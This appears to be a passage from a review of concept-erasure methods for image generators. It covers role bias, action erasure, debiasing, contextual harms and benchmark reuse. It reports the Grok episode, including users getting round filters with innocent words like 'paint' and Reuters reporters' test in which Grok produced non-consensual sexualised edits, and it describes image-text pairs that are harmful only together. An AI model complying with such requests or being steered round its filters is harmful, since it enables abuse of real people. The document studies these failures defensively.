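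Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran what amounts to a role-swap test on five generators. They chose ten actions, such as chasing, riding, feeding and carrying, and wrote prompts for a common order ("cat chasing mouse") and for its unusual reverse ("mouse chasing cat"). A vision-language model then scored how well each picture fitted its own prompt and the reversed one. These are the scores for four of the generators, in percent:

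| Generator | Common order: fit to own prompt | Common order: fit to reversed prompt | Unusual order: fit to own prompt | Unusual order: fit to reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 84.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.9 | 51.3 | 59.5 | 80.4 |
| AuraFlow2 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 84.7 |
| DALL-E 3 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 84.9 |

When the prompt described the unusual order, such as a mouse chasing a cat, every generator's pictures matched the reverse better. Rarity alone does not explain this, because the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that the many training pictures of cats chasing mice override the prompt.

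Fine-tuning SDXL on intermediate pictures, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat, shrank the gap between the scores for the right and wrong prompts from 23.1 to 7.9 points when the prompt was unusual. People preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to SDXL's in 69 percent of comparisons. But the fit to the right prompt rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. The gap shrank mostly because the pictures fit the wrong prompt less well, so the model had become less likely to draw a cat chasing a mouse but not much better at drawing a mouse chasing a cat.

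This bias could distort an erasure test in either direction. Pictures of adults with wine are presumably far more common than pictures of children with wine, so a generator asked for a drinking child may put the glass in an adult's hand. The harm would then seem rare even before erasure. If the harmful arrangement is more common, a prompt for the harmless reverse could produce the harmful picture. A fair test would therefore need prompts for both arrangements and a check that the harmful picture disappears while the harmless one remains.

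### Newer generators and their judges

The generators in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones follow prompts better but still make mistakes. *GenAgent* (2026) reports that two systems miss about a quarter of the marks on GenEval++, a demanding test of how exactly a picture matches a detailed prompt. GPT-4o scores 0.739 out of 1, and the paper's own system, which pairs a reasoning agent with the generator Qwen-Image, scores 0.725.

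*Composing People Together* (2026) presents a method for depicting several people in one scene. The method gets a handshake or a couple walking arm in arm right, but in its examples of failure, bystanders still look in the wrong direction, and a folder and a pair of glasses are missing from people's hands. These errors matter for relational harm because where people look and what they hold can determine whether a picture shows a threat or a humiliation.

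Automatic scores are a poor guide to these harms. In *MIBE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people compare pictures containing two to eight specified people, animals or objects. General models of human preference agreed with the human judges in 48.6 to 57.4 percent of cases, when guessing would give 50. Other common scores compare each figure with a reference picture but don't measure whether the right figure performs each action. An evaluator trained for this task agreed with the human consensus in 92 percent of pairs, so better detectors are possible.

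The human labels are also less certain for relations. The judges agreed closely on whether everyone was present (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately on whether the interactions were right (0.47). A detector for relational harm would have to learn from labels like these, and the labellers would also have to agree on what is harmful.

### Attempts to erase actions

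Few erasure papers test actions. Lu and colleagues tested only objects and styles, and they say that verbs, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence are outside the scope of their work.

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does include some actions. Its method connects words with similar text vectors in a graph, finds the eight words most closely linked to the target, and deletes matching words from the prompt before the model sees it. The paper shows pictures made after erasing "run" from "The little boy is running", "smile" from "A man is smiling" and "violence" from "Two men are fighting". The pictures are its only evidence that the method works for running and smiling.

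When Han and colleagues erased violence, shooting and pornography together, the CLIP score for violence fell from 29.2 to 19.3 and the score for shooting from 27.4 to 16.2. Pictures of Hello Kitty, the retained concept, did not change (FID 0), as one would expect from a method that leaves the weights alone and deletes nothing from a prompt about Hello Kitty.

Deleting words can work for fighting, which is violent whoever hits whom. It works poorly for the wine pictures, because "a child drinks wine beside an adult" and "an adult drinks wine beside a child" contain the same words. Deleting "wine" or "drinks" to block the first picture would also spoil the second.

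Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, test actions much more systematically. They target 20 actions in video generators, including kicking, stabbing and choking, and describe the erasure of motion as largely unexplored. Their method, MUTE, makes an extra prediction at each step from a version of the prompt with the verb neutralised. It then subtracts part of the difference:

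$$v_{\text{erased}}=v(c)-\alpha\,M\odot[v(c)-v(\tilde c)]$$

Here $v$ is the model's prediction, $c$ is the prompt, and $\tilde c$ is the same prompt with the verb's vectors replaced by the prompt's average vector. $M$ maps where the difference is largest, and $\alpha$ is the strength. In one example, a person who was kicking a door stands calmly in front of it instead.

Liu and Zhang used a video version of CLIP to score how well videos matched an action, and measured how far the score fell after erasure. On the generator Wan2.1, the average score fell by 1.24 with MUTE, 1.09 with VideoEraser, 0.33 with ESD and 0.09 with UCE. In a separate run on six actions, ESD's training error fell by about 97 percent, but the scores for punching and slapping rose. Methods developed on concepts such as painters and golf balls do not seem to work on actions without changes.

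MUTE's results are also uneven. On a second generator, CogVideoX, the score rose instead of falling for six of the 20 actions, including shooting. In a test on five actions, subtracting a random direction of the same size achieved about two thirds of MUTE's reduction. Much of that reduction may therefore come from disturbing the video in any way. The human ratings are stronger evidence for MUTE. Judges found that it suppressed the action better than VideoEraser in 58 percent of comparisons and worse in 12 percent, and saw no clear difference in the rest.

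MUTE targets a verb regardless of who performs the action or on whom. Erasing "kick" would also remove a child kicking a football. MUTE has no effect if the prompt describes a kick without using the word.

### Could the harmless arrangement serve as the anchor?

An existing method could, in principle, map the harmful sentence to its harmless counterpart. Suppose that one vector stands for each whole sentence, with $x$ for the child drinking and $y$ for the adult drinking. UCE would look for a matrix $W$ that sends $x$ to the old output for $y$ and leaves $y$ where it was:

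$$Wx=W^{\text{old}}y,\qquad Wy=W^{\text{old}}y\quad\Rightarrow\quad W(x-y)=0$$

The edited matrix discards whatever distinguishes the two sentences. If that difference mainly encodes that the child is the one drinking, the model may also have trouble drawing a child who drinks milk while an adult watches. If the difference is specific to wine, the edit could work well. Which is true depends on the text encoder, and an experiment with both kinds of prompt could settle it.

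### Erasing nudity can damage binding

Drawing a relation correctly depends on binding, the ability to attach each property or action to the right thing. Erasure can weaken binding even when the target has nothing to do with relations. Saha and colleagues found that models give attributes to the wrong object more often after an object has been erased. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) later examined the problem across 17 methods, each used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

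They measured erasure on 200 I2P prompts for which the base model had produced nudity. They then gave the models harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", from two tests of composition. The table shows nine methods' scores on one of these tests, T2I-CompBench++, where higher is better. "Position" refers to relations such as left and right, and the average covers all eight categories.

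| Model | Nudity removed | Colour | Position | Counting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.321 |
| FMN | 32% | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.310 |
| SPM | 59% | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.322 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 0.267 |
| ESD | 93% | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.287 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.324 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.321 |
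| ResAlign-u | 100% | 0.326 | 0.104 | 0.436 | 0.312 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.166 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.052 |

Six methods removed all the nudity, and four of them lost more than a third of their average composition score. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but their table has clear exceptions. ACE removed nearly all the nudity without lowering the average composition score, and ResAlign-u removed all of it while lowering the average by 3 percent. MACE removed less nudity than UCE and damaged composition far more.

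The other test, GenEval, shows the problem more directly. When the prompt named one object, the base model drew it in 92.5 percent of pictures and ESD nearly as often, in 90.3 percent. When the prompt named two, the base model drew both in 35.1 percent of pictures, ESD in 24.0 percent and UCE in 26.8 percent. UCE's good average on T2I-CompBench++ therefore does not reflect this loss. FID, the usual quality measure, also barely changes with such losses. MACE's average composition score fell by 17 percent, while its FID on COCO captions rose only from 17.87 to 18.82.

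Some of the percentage losses are small in absolute terms. The base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, put objects in the right position in only 3.3 percent of GenEval's pictures, so ESD's 31 percent loss amounts to about one picture in a hundred. Newer generators would make a better test, since this model had little spatial ability to begin with.

Neither test swaps roles. The nearest category in T2I-CompBench++ is "non-spatial", which covers relations such as holding something or talking to someone. It was the most stable of the eight categories, falling by 6.6 percent on average, but this stability may come from the measure. The values look like CLIP scores, which can stay fairly high when a picture contains roughly the right things in the wrong roles. Even EraseDiff, whose pictures had lost almost all their colours and positions, kept 64 percent of its non-spatial score.

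Damaged binding could also make it look as if a relational harm had been erased. A model that can no longer connect drinking to a particular person will draw fewer drinking children, but it will also make mistakes when asked for the harmless arrangement, an adult drinking beside a child.

### Stereotypes show only across many pictures

A stereotype links whole groups to roles, and it may not be visible in any single picture. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion drew a woman for only 6 percent of "CEO" prompts. Each picture of a male CEO is harmless, and a model that could not draw one would be worse. The harm lies in the proportion, so there is no single picture to erase. Changing one picture barely affects that proportion, and replacing the man with a woman in every picture would produce the opposite stereotype.

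UCE can adjust such proportions with the same closed-form edit that it uses for erasure. The difference is in the output that it assigns to a concept with text vector $c$. For erasure, the new output is that of an anchor $c^*$. For debiasing, the concept stays and the edit adds a measured amount of each attribute:

$$\text{erasing: } W^{\text{old}}c^*\qquad\text{debiasing: } W^{\text{old}}[c+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p]$$

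For "doctor", the vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ might stand for "male" and "female". The program generates a batch of doctors, uses CLIP to classify their gender, adjusts the weights $\alpha$, edits the model and repeats. Once the proportions are within five percentage points of the goal, it adds "doctor" to the list of retained concepts so that later edits to other professions don't undo the result. This procedure requires repeated measurements over many pictures, whereas erasure can use a fixed target output.

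Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues measured the remaining bias as

$$\Delta=\frac{|p_{\text{desired}}-p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}$$

where $p$ is the share of one gender. With a goal of 50 percent, equal numbers give 0 and pictures of only one gender give 1. Over 35 professions, with 250 pictures each, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.22. For a single profession, that would be a change from about 16 percent of the rarer gender to 39 percent. The best competing method reached 0.31. Sheriffs improved from 0.99 to 0.10 and doctors from 0.78 to 0.20. A model that also had artists' styles and nudity erased still reached 0.27.

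This is a substantial improvement, although CLIP both guided the edits and graded the result, so its mistakes about gender affect both. For race, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues judged the images by eye because they considered automatic classification too error-prone. They also found that biases interact. The prompt "a black person" gave 48 percent men and "a native american person" gave 96 percent, so balancing race alone could make the gender balance worse. The share of men also rose from 50 percent for "person" to 88 percent for "successful person".

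### Two people and one unassigned role

UCE's debiasing changes who appears when a prompt names a profession, but it does not address prompts that name two people and leave open which of them does something. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 140 prompts of this kind in English and Korean. In one, a truck driver and an optometrist are both present and one of them fails to help. The researchers labelled each picture as stereotypical, counter-stereotypical or neutral.

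Four proprietary generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, gave the role to the stereotypical person in 25.9 percent of photographs. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics. Part of the increase for comics arises because a comic has to tell a story, so the generators assign the role more often. With English prompts, GPT-Image-2's comics did not lean towards the stereotype overall, since 40 percent were stereotypical, about 43 percent were counter-stereotypical and only 16 percent were neutral.

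The stories could still be unequal when the roles were balanced. When the truck driver failed to help, the comic showed confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed, the reason given was a busy schedule. Counting who got which role would miss this difference, and so would a debiasing method that only equalized the numbers.

The two open models in the study, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, produced neutral pictures 93.6 percent of the time. Park and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak instruction following, since the models often left out the details that distinguished the two people. An erasure method tested on such models would have few biased roles to remove, as with harmful combinations.

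## Harms that depend on circumstances outside the image

A medical textbook could print a computer-generated nude to show how a skin disease spreads. If a student posts the same picture with a classmate's name under it and passes it off as a photograph of her, that is sexual harassment. Contextual harm is harm that depends on facts outside the image, such as consent, purpose, caption or audience. The same-pixels test identifies it by checking whether the harm goes away when the circumstances change but the pixels stay the same.

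A photograph of a bombed apartment block can illustrate a news report, or someone can send it as a threat with the words "you're next". A picture of rats on a rubbish heap is harmless until someone adds a caption that names an ethnic group. If a model generated the image of the apartment block, even the news report is harmful unless it labels the image as generated, because readers would otherwise take it as evidence that the attack happened.

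Some images, such as pictures of child sexual abuse, are harmful whatever the circumstances. The paired concepts in EraseBench, such as a fight and a boxing match, don't test for harm that depends on context, because the two pictures in a pair look different.

### The argument about the limits of erasure

The test leads to a short argument:

1. Erasure changes which images a model produces for which prompts.
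2. Some harms are not fixed by the image and the prompt.
3. So no erasure can remove exactly those harms.

Let $x$ be an image, $p$ everything the model receives (the prompt and any uploaded photograph), and $k$ the circumstances in which someone uses the result. The model never receives $k$, so for a harmful use $k_1$ and a harmless use $k_2$,

$$P_\theta(x\mid p,k_1)=P_\theta(x\mid p,k_2)=P_\theta(x\mid p)$$

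An erased model that never draws the picture for the harasser never draws it for the textbook either.

The first premise follows from the definition of erasure. The argument would not apply to a system that also checked a signed consent form before generating an image, but that would be because of the check and not the erasure.

The second premise seems easy to satisfy, even though it requires the same prompt as well as the same image. An illustrator and a harasser could both type "photograph of a naked woman, standing, plain background", and someone who wants the image of rats for a hateful post can ask for rats.

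### What US law makes decisive

The law on intimate images supports the second premise, because much of what it asks about is invisible in the picture. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which the US Congress passed to deal with intimate images published without consent, a "digital forgery" is an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered by software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Knowingly publishing one of an adult online is a crime if four conditions hold:

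- the person did not consent to the publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern;
- the publication causes harm, or the publisher intends it to.

None of these can be established from a generator's prompt. The image has not been published yet, and even a signed consent form might not be enough, because under the Act consent to the making of a picture does not establish consent to its publication.

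The Act also has exceptions, including one for good-faith disclosure in medical education and one for people who publish pictures of themselves. It would therefore treat the textbook and the harasser differently for publishing the same image. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort is a separate offence, punishable by up to 18 months in prison when the victim is an adult.

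When the person depicted is a minor, consent is irrelevant, and the offence depends on whether the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone sexually. Child pornography falls under other, older laws. The boundaries of the offence are also not fully settled. The Congressional Research Service points out in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that neither this Act nor the statute it amends defines "knowingly" or "publish".

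### Erasure can still make the harm rarer

One objection is that erasure doesn't need to be exact. A model that cannot draw nudes cannot make them for a harasser, and preventing that may justify losing some textbook illustrations.

Erasure prevents harmless uses of a picture along with harmful ones, so its value depends on who is asking. Suppose that 1,000 people send the same prompt, a share $h$ of them with harmful plans, and that erasure stops a share $r$ of the pictures. It then prevents $1000\,r\,h$ harmful uses and $1000\,r\,(1-h)$ harmless ones. With invented values of $r=0.9$ and $h=0.9$, it prevents 810 harmful uses and 90 harmless ones. If $h$ is 0.05 instead, it prevents 45 harmful uses and 855 harmless ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless uses prevented depends only on $h$, so a stronger erasure method cannot improve it for requests that look alike.

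$h$ must be tiny for rats on a rubbish heap, and erasing rats would be absurd. It is probably close to 1 for requests to undress a stranger in a photograph.

### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, people sent huge numbers of such requests to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into the social network X. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026). In July 2025, xAI had introduced a model that better preserved a person's face when it edited a photograph. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those that other people had posted.

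The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that about 3 million sexualised images followed in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. The Commissioner cites this estimate but takes no position on the exact volume.

For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European organisation AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok's account on X had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. It found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people were women. Only 6 percent of the images showed public figures. Ninety-five percent of the posts that called on Grok were replies to someone else's post.

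X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". AI Forensics reports that simple, direct requests worked. Both accounts may be true of different users, but if direct requests worked, the safeguards were weak.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies needed express consent from the people depicted and had no process for getting it. The companies replied that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool and ran it commercially.

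Other cases are still open. The British regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) in January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content, but has produced no findings yet. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued over the images. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the states allege that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weak to attract users.

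### When the prompt contains the context

Another objection is that people often reveal their purpose in the prompt. If someone types "undress my colleague so I can embarrass him", the harmful circumstance is part of $p$, and the system could respond to it.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested this with Grok in January 2026, after X had announced new restrictions. They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other in clothes, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok, in invented stories, that the subjects had not agreed. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases, and in 17 of those the reporters had specifically said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round it complied in 29 of 43. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the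 same or nearly the same requests.

A system can refuse a request when the user says the subject hasn't consented, though Grok mostly didn't. But the refusals don't show that the other three chatbots can distinguish requests made with consent from those made without it. Reuters reports no matching requests in which the subject had agreed, and the chatbots may refuse all such edits of real people. A user can also leave out that the subject didn't consent, or falsely claim that they did.

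The people in the test photographs were the reporters, who had presumably agreed to take part, so the prompt's account of their consent was false. If that account had been true, the same output would have been abuse.

Reading the prompt therefore catches careless or boastful users. An erasure method could train on prompts that mention humiliation or missing consent, but this would mostly teach users to leave those words out.

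### Erasing nudity or erasing the person

Suppose that xAI had applied one of the two standard kinds of erasure before launch, and that it had worked perfectly. The table gives the likely result for several kinds of picture:

| Picture | With "nudity" erased | With listed people's likenesses erased |
|---|---|---|
| A named celebrity, naked, from a text prompt | prevented | prevented |
| A stranger's photograph, edited to show her naked | prevented | not prevented |
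| A stranger's photograph, edited to put her in a bikini | not prevented | not prevented |
| A Muslim woman's photograph, edited to remove her hijab | not prevented | not prevented |
| A nude of nobody in particular, for a textbook | lost | kept |
| A cartoon of a politician, fully clothed | kept | lost, if the politician is on the list |

Erasing nudity would have stopped the worst material, the fully explicit pictures and videos made by the standalone version of Grok. AI Forensics describes these as far more extreme than what appeared on X. But erasing nudity would probably have left most of the sexualised pictures in the X sample, which showed people in minimal clothing, often bikinis. AI Forensics objects to legal definitions limited to "sexually explicit" content because they miss such pictures, along with other intimate harms such as the removal of a hijab.

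Developers could add "bikini" to the concepts they erase, as Amara and colleagues did in EraseBench, where gymnastic attire was the related concept to preserve. But this would also remove bikinis from harmless images such as swimwear advertisements and holiday scenes, and it would not address the hijab case.

Erasing nudity would also have conflicted with xAI's business. In August 2025, the company had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity. A company that sells nudity as a feature will not erase it, so it has to separate permitted nudes from abusive ones in some other way.

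Erasing likenesses would have achieved less. The usual method breaks the link between a name and a face, but someone editing a photograph doesn't need the name because the photograph already shows the face. Most victims were not public figures, so no developer could have listed them in advance. Blocking every picture of a public figure would have removed 6 percent of the sample, including some harmless pictures.

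Removing a person's likeness from a model suits celebrities better, provided that users type a name and don't upload a picture. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Removing a famous woman's likeness would block bikini images of her as well as nudes, but it would also block ordinary portraits and satire.

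### A narrower capability as a stand-in

A developer could instead target only the act of undressing a real person, which is the best of the three objections to the argument. The model could still generate nudity and portraits separately, and few people would have a harmless reason to ask for the combination.

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* is a law that prohibits access to "nudification" technology. The second version of the bill, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606*, covers pictures of identifiable people that are realistic enough to convince a reasonable viewer that the intimate part shown is really theirs. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes this as a shift from banning harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it. A separate bill in the Minnesota Legislature takes the older approach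 and would make nudifying someone a felony if the offender knew, or had reason to know, that the person had not consented.

The ban on the technology took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had already sued. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports that the company argues the law restricts protected speech, while the state calls it narrowly tailored. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, so whether the ban is too broad is still undecided.

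The same-pixels test shows how a stand-in like this fails. A general block on the capability would also stop a surgeon from showing a patient, on her own photograph, what a breast reconstruction would look like. It would not stop the bikini pictures, because they add no intimate part.

But blocking some images made with consent may be an acceptable error. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledges that some people might consent to sexualised deepfakes of themselves, and that checking consent could be impractical on a public platform. The Commissioner concludes that the companies should therefore have prevented these deepfakes altogether. When the harm is severe and nobody can verify the circumstances that would make an image acceptable, blocking the whole category is reasonable.

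This reply works for undressing because the harmful uses share a distinctive operation. It doesn't work for the rats or the bombed building, where the model does nothing unusual and the harm begins when someone later adds words to the image.

### Images and text that are harmful only together

Researchers who work on multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, have studied this problem more directly than erasure researchers have. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes the central case as

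$$S_tS_i\rightarrow U$$

meaning that a safe text and a safe image lead to an unsafe result. Two of the benchmarks that it uses, SIUO and part of HoliSafe, consist of such cases. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which introduces the benchmark Uni-SafeBench, includes them as well, along with a task closer to the Grok case, in which a harmless picture comes with an instruction to edit it into something harmful.

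Some of this work starts from pairs already known to be harmful. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) tells an AI judge that the risk is known and asks it to trace how an item in the pair is associated with something hazardous. This tests whether the judge can explain a hidden meaning, but not how often it would find hidden meanings in innocent posts.

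*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) does measure false alarms. Its test cases begin with a pair of scenes, one safe and one unsafe, which the researchers split into several pictures that are each harmless alone. These are the results for six systems when they saw the pictures joined into one image:

| System | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Guardrails | 10.5% | 4.9% |
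| OpenAI Omni | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Tencent IMS | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% |

Three commercial moderation filters each missed at least 70 percent of the unsafe sets. General models did much better, though Gemini still missed more than a quarter. Newer models may do better. The test combines pictures with other pictures, so the results may not apply to pictures with captions.

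A set of pictures can be harmful even if the prompt for each one is harmless. If a user requests the pictures separately, an erased model has no target to suppress, and only a system that sees the whole set can detect the harm.

Whether an image is harmful can also depend on what the user wants done with it. *COMIC* (2026) describes a safety gate that splits each request into an operation, such as translating or summarising, and the part of the image to which it applies, then judges the two together. The same picture can therefore pass with one operation and fail with another. For example, a photograph of a clothed woman should pass with "describe" and fail with "undress". A gate like this has more information than the vision-language judges in erasure tests, which usually receive only the finished picture, but it still cannot determine who consented.

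### What falls to filters, provenance marks and rules of use

Filters can use more information than an erased model can, including the uploaded photograph, the earlier conversation and the user's record. Developers can also change them quickly. In the AI Forensics samples, the share of Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 percent by mid-January. X had also restricted image generation to paying users, which may explain part of that fall.

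The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say from what total. They have since improved detection of requests to remove clothing, and xAI is testing a filter that accounts for a prompt's context. The Commissioner found in June that the companies had not yet shown that these safeguards work.

Provenance marks, such as a watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated, help when the harm is deception. They could expose a false war photograph or a nude passed off as real, but they do little for a woman whose colleagues know the picture is fake and share it anyway. A prominent label might even exclude a picture from the US definition of a digital forgery, which covers only pictures that a reasonable person could mistake for authentic ones.

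Rules of use can involve the person depicted, who can supply the missing fact about consent. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, she can send a platform a signed request that briefly states her good-faith belief that the picture is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The platform does not have to prove the claim first, and it is not liable if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Platforms will sometimes remove pictures that should have stayed up, and they act only after publication, when other people may already have saved the image.

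Users can remove the filter and the watermark from an open-weight model, so erasing the concept before publication is the only one of these safeguards left. The model's publisher therefore has a better reason to give up the ability to generate harmless nudes than a company that controls its own service, although further training can restore that ability.

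## Whether the choice of tests explains the form of the methods

Most erasure methods start from a name and change what the model does with it. This works well for Van Gogh and golf balls, less well for illegal activity, and hardly at all for harms that depend on roles or circumstances. Perhaps researchers simply ended up with the methods that their tests rewarded. As a causal argument, this has four premises:

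1. Papers reuse the same few test concepts.
2. Researchers keep or drop methods according to their scores on those concepts.
3. The methods that score well exploit what those concepts share: a name, a consistent look and an obvious harmless substitute.
4. Harder concepts lack some or all of these features.

### Reuse is normal in machine learning

There is strong evidence that researchers reuse the same test concepts, even when they change the base model. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied their method to Stable Diffusion 3 as well as version 1.4. On the newer model they still tested nudity, Van Gogh, church, garbage truck, parachute and tench.

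Erasure research is not unusual in relying on a few popular datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counted how many papers used each dataset listed on Papers With Code, a website that collected test results. In computer vision, the most popular 5 percent of datasets accounted for as many papers as the other 95 percent. Age presumably explains part of this, since older datasets have had longer to attract papers. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 21 percent accounted for as many papers as the rest.

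Relying on the same few datasets does harm when those datasets have quirks. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, warns that models can score well by exploiting accidental patterns in the data instead of doing the intended task. Erasure methods can do something similar when tested on celebrities, because breaking the link to the name is usually enough for a good score.

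### Do scores decide which methods survive?

The evidence on this question is thinner. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs twelve erasure methods under shared conditions, with a public leaderboard that compares them on nudity. One of the twelve is CoGFD, which is designed to erase combinations of concepts while sparing the individual concepts. A nudity test does little to measure that ability, although the library also measures how well images follow prompts with several parts.

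However, a method can stay in use despite low scores. ESD does poorly on nudity in several recent comparisons, yet new papers still use it as a baseline and build on its code. Low scores probably matter more before publication, when a team decides whether to write up a new idea. Nobody has counted the ideas that teams abandoned, so this premise is plausible but mostly unproven.

### Signs of tuning to a type of concept

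ESD had separate versions for different types of concept from the start. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention weights, for a named artist's style. They recommend ESD-u, which changes the other weights, for nudity and objects. The choice makes sense, but the user has to know which type of concept they are erasing, and neither version is meant for a relation between people.

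*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a method for newer generators, chooses anchors differently for styles and objects. For a style, the anchor for "a painting by" the artist is "a painting". For an object, the anchor is a broader category or, if there is no clear one, a distinctly different member of the same category. A language model can propose the anchor, with instructions to avoid anything too abstract and pick something the generator can draw clearly. These rules would be hard to apply to hate. Its broader categories, such as "attitude" or "emotion", are too abstract, and it is not clear what a different member of the same category would look like.

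Word lists need similar care. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) steers away from nudity with seven terms, including "Naked", "Erotic Art" and "Sexual Acts". A separate procedure selected these terms, and a new target would need a new list.

Researchers also tune numerical settings on easy or familiar targets. Han and colleagues show how GrOCE's three main settings affect the erasure of Snoopy. Yin and colleagues tested the settings of S-GRACE on nudity. One setting controls how close the search for leftover traces of the target must stay to the target's meaning. The UnlearnDiff attack succeeded 13 percent of the time at the value they chose, 74 percent at zero, and 37 percent when the value was too high. In a preliminary experiment they used a value ten times smaller for churches than for nudity and Van Gogh, so the best value may depend on the concept. Some of S-GRACE's weakness on violence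 could therefore come from settings that suit nudity.

### Which features the harder concepts lack

The fourth premise is true by definition for contextual harm, since the same picture can be harmless in another context. It is only partly true for violence, which has many visible signs that people can list and replace. Illegal activity and relational harm fall in between.

### Does the ranking change on harder concepts?

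If methods are fitted to the standard concepts, those that rank highest on these concepts should often rank lower on harder ones. No study appears to have ranked the same methods on both standard concepts and relational or contextual harms. The closest comparison for broad concepts is by Chen and colleagues, who tested thirteen methods on nudity, violence and horror with the same detector. The table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures that nine of these methods removed on the I2P prompts. A negative figure means that the erased model produced more unsafe pictures than the base model. Negative prompting is a feature of Stable Diffusion that steers each picture away from a list of unwanted words.

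| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Negative prompting | 83 | 95 | 74 |
| SalUn | 81 | 76 | 36 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72 | 94 | 45 |
| MACE | 65 | 57 | −14 |
| UCE | 65 | 65 | 5 |
| ESD-u | 64 | 18 | 2 |
| Concept ablation | 47 | 79 | 27 |
| ESD-x | 42 | 40 | 17 |

The two strongest settings of Safe Latent Diffusion took the top two places for all three themes, followed by negative prompting. The order of the other methods changed a good deal from theme to theme. MACE, UCE and ESD-u had similar scores on nudity but very different scores on violence.

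For all thirteen methods, the rank correlation calculated from these results is 0.80 between nudity and violence and 0.78 between nudity and horror, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For the nine methods that change the model's weights, it falls to 0.52 and 0.43. Nine methods are too few for a precise estimate, but a nudity score seems to be a mediocre guide to how well such a method will do on horror.

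The cause could be the settings rather than the methods themselves. Chen and colleagues used the general settings recommended in the original papers, because finding the best settings for each concept would have taken extensive testing. Those recommendations mostly come from work on the standard concepts. Retuning ESD on horror would help settle the matter. If its performance recovered, the standard tests would have shaped ESD's default settings but not limited what the method can do.

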